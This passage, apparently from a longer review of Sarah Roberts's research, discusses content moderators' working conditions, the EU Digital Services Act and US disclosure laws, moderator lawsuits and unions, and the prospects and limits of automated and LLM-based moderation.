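European Union law now requires much of what the principles recommend. The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 17, 2024, according to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025). Platforms must tell users why they removed a post, let them contest the decision and publish regular reports. Services that reach about 10 percent of the EU's population each month have the strictest duties. Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the European Commission, which supervises these services, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

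Meta had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, under which users should be able to submit new information with an appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view under the Digital Services Act that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain or support their appeals properly. In December 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission can fine Meta if it breaks a binding commitment, whereas the Santa Clara Principles are voluntary and carry no fines.

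Article 42 is the most important provision for Roberts's subject. Every six months, the largest platforms must report how many people they assign to moderation for the EU in each of its official languages, along with those people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. The article doesn't mention pay, hourly quotas or contract length.

X's early reports show why such figures are useful. In the fall of 2023, X counted 2,294 moderators, of whom 81 could work in German and one in Dutch. YouTube, a much larger service, reported almost 17,000. By the following spring, X's total had fallen by almost 20 percent, and its moderators covered seven EU languages instead of eleven. In May 2024, the Commission ordered X to explain the drop. After the 2022 cuts, by contrast, outsiders had to piece together Twitter's staffing from leaks and a departing manager's tweets.

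The Commission could demand an explanation, but the Act sets no minimum number of moderators. The Commission's 120 million euro fine against X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and data-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

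A German law from before the Act affected staffing more directly, by giving platforms 24 hours to delete obviously unlawful posts. Roberts told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies suddenly needed a call center in Germany, with people who knew the language and culture. The deadline created jobs, but it also gave companies a reason to delete lawful posts when in doubt.

Reporting duties also have side effects. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, compares the Act's approach to running a factory, where enough procedures are supposed to make messy human behavior predictable. MegaTech's contractors already worked in something like a factory. If regulators reward what is easy to count, companies may make moderation even more factory-like.

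### American disclosure laws and the First Amendment

Several American states have tried to require disclosure too. California passed a law in 2022 that made large platforms report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. X sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in September 2024 that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment. In a settlement the following February, California agreed not to enforce them. New York passed a similar law in December 2024, and X sued over it in June 2025.

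Under Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. California argued that the reports it required fell into this category. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a company that has to say what it counts as hate speech or disinformation is taking a position on a contested political question.

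The Texas and Florida laws in Moody v. NetChoice also required platforms to explain individual removals. An appeals court blocked Florida's requirement as too burdensome, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021, but it let Florida require platforms to publish their general standards. Another appeals court upheld Texas's requirements. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside and sent the cases back without settling how much a state may require.

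A law that required companies to report only how many moderators they use, and in which languages, would probably be easier to defend than California's, because companies can report these facts about their operations without defining hate speech. Roberts has not proposed such a law, but it would suit her findings better than requiring another count of deleted posts.

### Who can use the figures

The risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people use them. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the Act's disclosures give no meaningful insight into moderation decisions. ITIF is a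 think tank with technology companies among its donors, but X's suspension figures show that the complaint has some basis.

Two of Roberts's co-authors, but not Roberts herself, called companies' voluntary transparency reports "an impoverished first step" in the conclusion to their 2020 article. They suggested giving approved researchers protected access to company data and requiring every platform to disclose some information. Roberts has said little about these measures. She put her name to the Santa Clara Principles, and in 2019 she expected the pressure on American companies to come from Europe. She has no known published view on the Act's staffing reports or the state disclosure laws.

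Disclosure is most useful when it reaches someone who can act on it. Under the European Act, a user who learns why a post was removed can take the case to an independent body. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases by May 2026. These cases came from people who chose to complain, so they don't give an error rate, and platforms don't have to follow the rulings. Still, a ruling on their own case helps a user more than a quarterly total does.

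Moderators gain much less from these reports. A platform can truthfully report that it offers counseling, but that doesn't give its contractors time to use it or protect their jobs if they do. Workers told Roberts that they avoided counseling because they would have to leave the queue and walk past the boss to get there.

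## Labor standards and automated moderation

In *Commercial Content Moderation And Worker Wellness*, a February 2018 essay for Techdirt, Roberts attributed moderators' reluctance to use counseling partly to a fear of looking unfit for the job. The Technology Coalition, a group formed by large technology companies, had published a guidebook on supporting staff who see child sexual abuse material. Roberts called the guidebook a start, but it didn't cover the other things moderators see, such as cruelty to animals, and the coalition included none of the contracting firms that employ many moderators. She knew of no public study that had measured moderators' mental health at the start of the job and followed it over time.

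She described these gaps as opportunities for companies to work with academics, health professionals and labor advocates. In nearly all her requests on moderators' behalf, she likewise asks companies to do better but doesn't say what the law should require of them.

### What Roberts has asked for

Roberts's clearest statement on pay came in 2019, about a month after Facebook announced a raise for all its contract moderators in the United States. She told UCLA she was "very heartened", but called it "a fairly limited improvement". Facebook hadn't yet announced anything for its moderators in other countries, and she wondered whether other companies would follow. She had good reason to worry, because the moderators she met in Manila had already lost work to cheaper competitors in India, and a raise in one country gives a company another reason to send the work elsewhere.

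Roberts has criticized the use of contractors without saying what should replace it. In 2017 she told UCLA that contractors without health care might need therapy because of the job, and that nobody had to provide it after they left. She credited companies for measures such as adequate breaks and mandatory sessions with psychologists. She asked the industry to be "more honest, open and engaged".

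Roberts has spoken plainly about workload but has never proposed a maximum quota. On Community Signal in November 2022, she challenged Elon Musk to spend a day as a frontline moderator, making 1,000 to 2,000 decisions with more than 90 percent accuracy. When the pandemic began in March 2020, she also described the technical and ethical problems of moving more moderation work into people's homes, according to UCLA.

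Roberts objects to non-disclosure agreements partly because they cut moderators off from friends who might help them. She has also said that labor organizing puts useful pressure on companies. She is not known to have proposed banning the agreements or requiring companies to recognize unions, though readers can reasonably infer that she would welcome both.

### Better conditions at FanBase

*We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, a 2023 paper by Roberts, Wood and Eadon, contains some of the best evidence on what good conditions can achieve. In late 2020 they interviewed 19 people who moderated "FanBase", their pseudonym for a platform made up of millions of chat rooms. The company employed its moderators directly and, according to its head of policy, paid them an average of $90,000 a year. It expected experienced moderators to handle 500 reports a week. At MegaTech, Breen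 reviewed at least 1,500 videos in a day, though a report at FanBase could concern an entire chat room.

FanBase's moderators could opt out of certain kinds of material and ask colleagues for a second opinion. They also helped make the rules. When false claims about the 2020 election began to appear in some chat rooms, junior staff joined an hour or two of debate about what to do. At MegaTech, Breen was free to argue about blackface, but his arguments changed nothing.

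The work still hurt people. One moderator could no longer watch some scenes of violence against women in PG-13 films. He blamed a previous employer but said FanBase's better pay didn't change this. He compared himself to a soldier coming home from war with little to show for it financially. Another, who often worked on child abuse material, felt the company's wellness program brought up trauma without teaching him how to deal with it. Several resented earning less than the engineers. Roberts and colleagues concluded that even FanBase undervalued its moderators, and hoped for more "remuneration, support and social recognition".

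More than half of the interviewees had been at FanBase for seven months or less, so the study can't show how they fared in the long run. But it suggests a limit to what labor standards can do, because FanBase already did much of what Roberts wants and some of its moderators were still struggling with what they had seen.

### Suing over the work

A moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) who sues over working conditions is complaining about what the company itself did, such as setting the quota too high or failing to provide treatment. The company could fix those problems without changing anything the public sees. The dentist's lawsuit against YouTube, by contrast, concerns what a user said. Section 230 therefore looks like a poor defense against the moderator's claim, although a company could still argue that the injury began with someone else's post.

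In 2016, two Microsoft employees who had started moderating in 2007 sued the company in Washington State. Both were on total disability by the time Roberts discussed the case with UCLA in 2017. In her Techdirt essay, she took the lawsuit as a sign that companies might be liable if they didn't shield moderators where possible and give them adequate psychological support.

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over inadequate mental health support for content moderators. The settlement covered more than 11,000 moderators, an average of less than $4,750 each before legal fees. The moderators worked for contracting firms, so the case shows that a platform can pay for harm to people it doesn't employ. But because Facebook settled, no court decided whether it had owed the moderators a duty of care.

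Outsourcing makes it hard to determine who is responsible for moderators' working conditions. The platform writes the rules and usually controls the software, while the contractor hires the moderators, pays them and arranges any counseling. If a moderator sues, the contractor can blame the platform's targets, and the platform can argue that it never employed her.

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large Nairobi office, once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). About 185 moderators sued Meta and its contractors in Kenya after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed and let the moderators' claims proceed. It didn't decide whether Meta had wronged them, and it awarded no money.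 If the moderators win, platforms that send work abroad will find it harder to leave the legal risk with a contractor.

Moderators in Nairobi have organized too. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyans still do underpaid moderation and AI training, and that the Data Labelers Association is now fighting for better treatment. For *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Blackwell held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, and came to see solidarity among workers as the basis for changing the industry. She includes not only frontline reviewers but also people such as researchers and engineers, who are often harder to replace. Their involvement could help, because a contractor's staff have little leverage when the platform can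 move the contract.

### Her answer to automation

If moderation harms people even at a good employer, a company might do better to automate it. In October 2020, the host of The Tech Humanist Show asked Roberts whether she wanted more artificial intelligence in moderation. Roberts said people might expect her to, given her concern for workers. She accepted the idea "in theory" but gave four reasons for doubting it.

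Moderation software can't call a journalist or give an interview to a researcher, as moderators had done in breach of their non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders would also struggle to audit it. The closest substitute for an interview would be reading the code, and Roberts thought getting access to it would be much harder than finding moderators willing to talk, which had already been hard. She asked what would then check the companies' power to decide what the tools kept and removed.

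Her third reason was that software misses context. It might detect that a video broke a rule but not that it was cultural expression or an appeal from activists in a war zone, and so make no exception. She expected companies to set their tools to be stricter than human moderators, which would mean more wrongful removals. Finally, people have to label the examples from which the software learns. Companies were hiring workers to do this, which Roberts called "moderation before the fact".

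In 2019 Roberts told The Verge, in *Why AI can't fix content moderation*, that algorithms also "don't form a union". She expected moderation to keep relying on both people and machines, and said she had seen only increases in hiring. That was true of Facebook, which announced in 2018 that it would roughly triple its safety and security staff to about 30,000 (Kelley, 2026, *Everything in Moderation*).

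In March 2020, Roberts wrote that Facebook's automated systems had deleted harmless and even newsworthy posts after the company sent employees home that month and relied more on automation. But Facebook made the change hurriedly in an emergency, so it isn't a fair test of what careful automation could do.

### What has changed since 2020

Some of Roberts's argument depended on the technology of the time. She repeated an engineer's remark that "whatever the algorithm is doing, it's not watching the video." Today's models can analyze the pictures and speech in a video and compare them with a written rule. In 2017 she said that nothing moderated as well, as fast or as cheaply as a person. That is no longer a safe assumption about speed or cost.

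Earlier moderation systems, called classifiers, typically learned each rule from a large set of posts that people had already sorted. A company can instead give a large language model (LLM) the text of the rule and ask whether a post breaks it. This should reduce the labeling needed for each new rule, but people still produce training data and check the results. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, says many people who label data for systems that flag hateful posts work on platforms that pay by the task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes data workers in the United States with low wages, unpaid training time and no mental health protections, some of whom are training AI to automate jobs.

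Roberts's point about accountability would still apply if the software made no mistakes. Santos objected to MegaTech's rules on Syrian and Mexican videos and told a researcher about them. A perfect automated system would have applied those rules exactly and done neither. Gillespie (2020) similarly argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should."

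Even so, Roberts underestimates how well outsiders could audit software if they had access to it. A researcher could submit thousands of similar videos, change only the country in the description, and compare the results, which nobody could do with a tired contractor. But companies control that access. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says that platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automated systems or made misleading statements about them.

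Automation also doesn't remove every potential whistleblower, since people still build and manage the software. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed that the company's tools for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. York and McSherry (2026) repeat the figure in their EFF post, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*. Haugen's leak supports Roberts's view that the public needs insiders, although Haugen wasn't a moderator.

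The 77 percent figure is for older classifiers and does not show how often an LLM would make the same mistake. Poorly labeled data can affect both kinds of system. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found errors and inconsistencies in labeled data for languages and dialects including Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because, according to EFF, companies had hired too few people who spoke them. If a company uses such data to train an LLM or check its accuracy, errors made by underpaid or unqualified labelers can affect the system's decisions. Better labor standards for labelers could therefore benefit users too.

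How well LLMs moderate in practice is still disputed. In their post *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) allow that AI models might become more precise and reduce wrongful removals, but say "the jury is still out". The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, announced research in October on how companies should use the models (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). In a comment to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors online hate, listed problems it considers relevant to LLMs, including interpreting context and uneven enforcement against accounts with large audiences.

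Companies are already cutting moderation jobs. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred jobs in Britain at risk, saying it would rely more on AI and move some of the work to other European offices. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, wrote in 2026 that layoffs had just affected many experienced safety staff, though it gave no figures. Job losses alone don't prove that software can do the work, because companies have also relaxed their rules. YouTube, for example, told its moderators to leave up some material they would previously have removed. Blackwell notes that Meta also announced a large reduction in automated detection in January 2025.

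### Which posts to automate

Automation can spare moderators some harmful material even if it doesn't take over all their work. Fingerprint databases like America Online's already save people from judging the same child abuse image again. EFF considers relief for moderators the main benefit of automation, but notes that people who train the models face similar harm.

The most disturbing posts may be among the easiest to recognize. A FanBase moderator told Roberts and colleagues that he could identify gore in under two seconds. Software could hide such images immediately, and if the user appealed, a person could review the decision from a written description or a blurred version of the picture. This would greatly reduce what moderators have to see.

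Automation may spare moderators much of the worst material but still leave them some of the hardest decisions about it, including what to do with war footage. A film of a bombed school can look like any other gore, and its value as evidence may depend on where it came from and who recorded it. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could tell how much evidence of serious crimes was being lost when platforms removed content. Companies could keep removed footage in a secure archive for investigators, but someone would still have to decide what the public should see.

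### EFF's recommendations and Roberts's own

York and McSherry make eight recommendations, six for companies and two for lawmakers. They want companies to use software to assist human moderators instead of replacing them, and to disclose when and how they use it. They say companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and let users appeal and explain the context to a human moderator. They also want companies to assess how their moderation affects human rights, publish the results, and check that outside vendors follow the same principles.

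Lawmakers should not require automated moderation, directly or in effect. A deadline too short for human moderators to meet could have that effect. Lawmakers also should not dictate design choices to favor or disfavor particular speech.

None of the eight recommendations sets terms for moderators' or labelers' pay, workload or psychological care, even though EFF acknowledges the harm to both groups. The vendor audits come closest, but a contractor could treat every user fairly and still exhaust its staff. Roberts's work is most useful here because it shows why these workers need their own protections.

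Roberts has supported two of these duties through the Santa Clara Principles, though only as voluntary measures. Platforms would disclose in their notices when software had detected a post, and they would let users appeal to a person.

Regular audits follow from the questions Roberts asked in 2020, but she did not propose a system for carrying them out. She predicted that people would remain involved in moderation, but this was not a proposal to require it by law. Minimum pay and psychological care for labelers would fit her view that labeling is a form of moderation, as would legal protection for employees who expose faults in automated systems, but she is not known to have proposed any of these.
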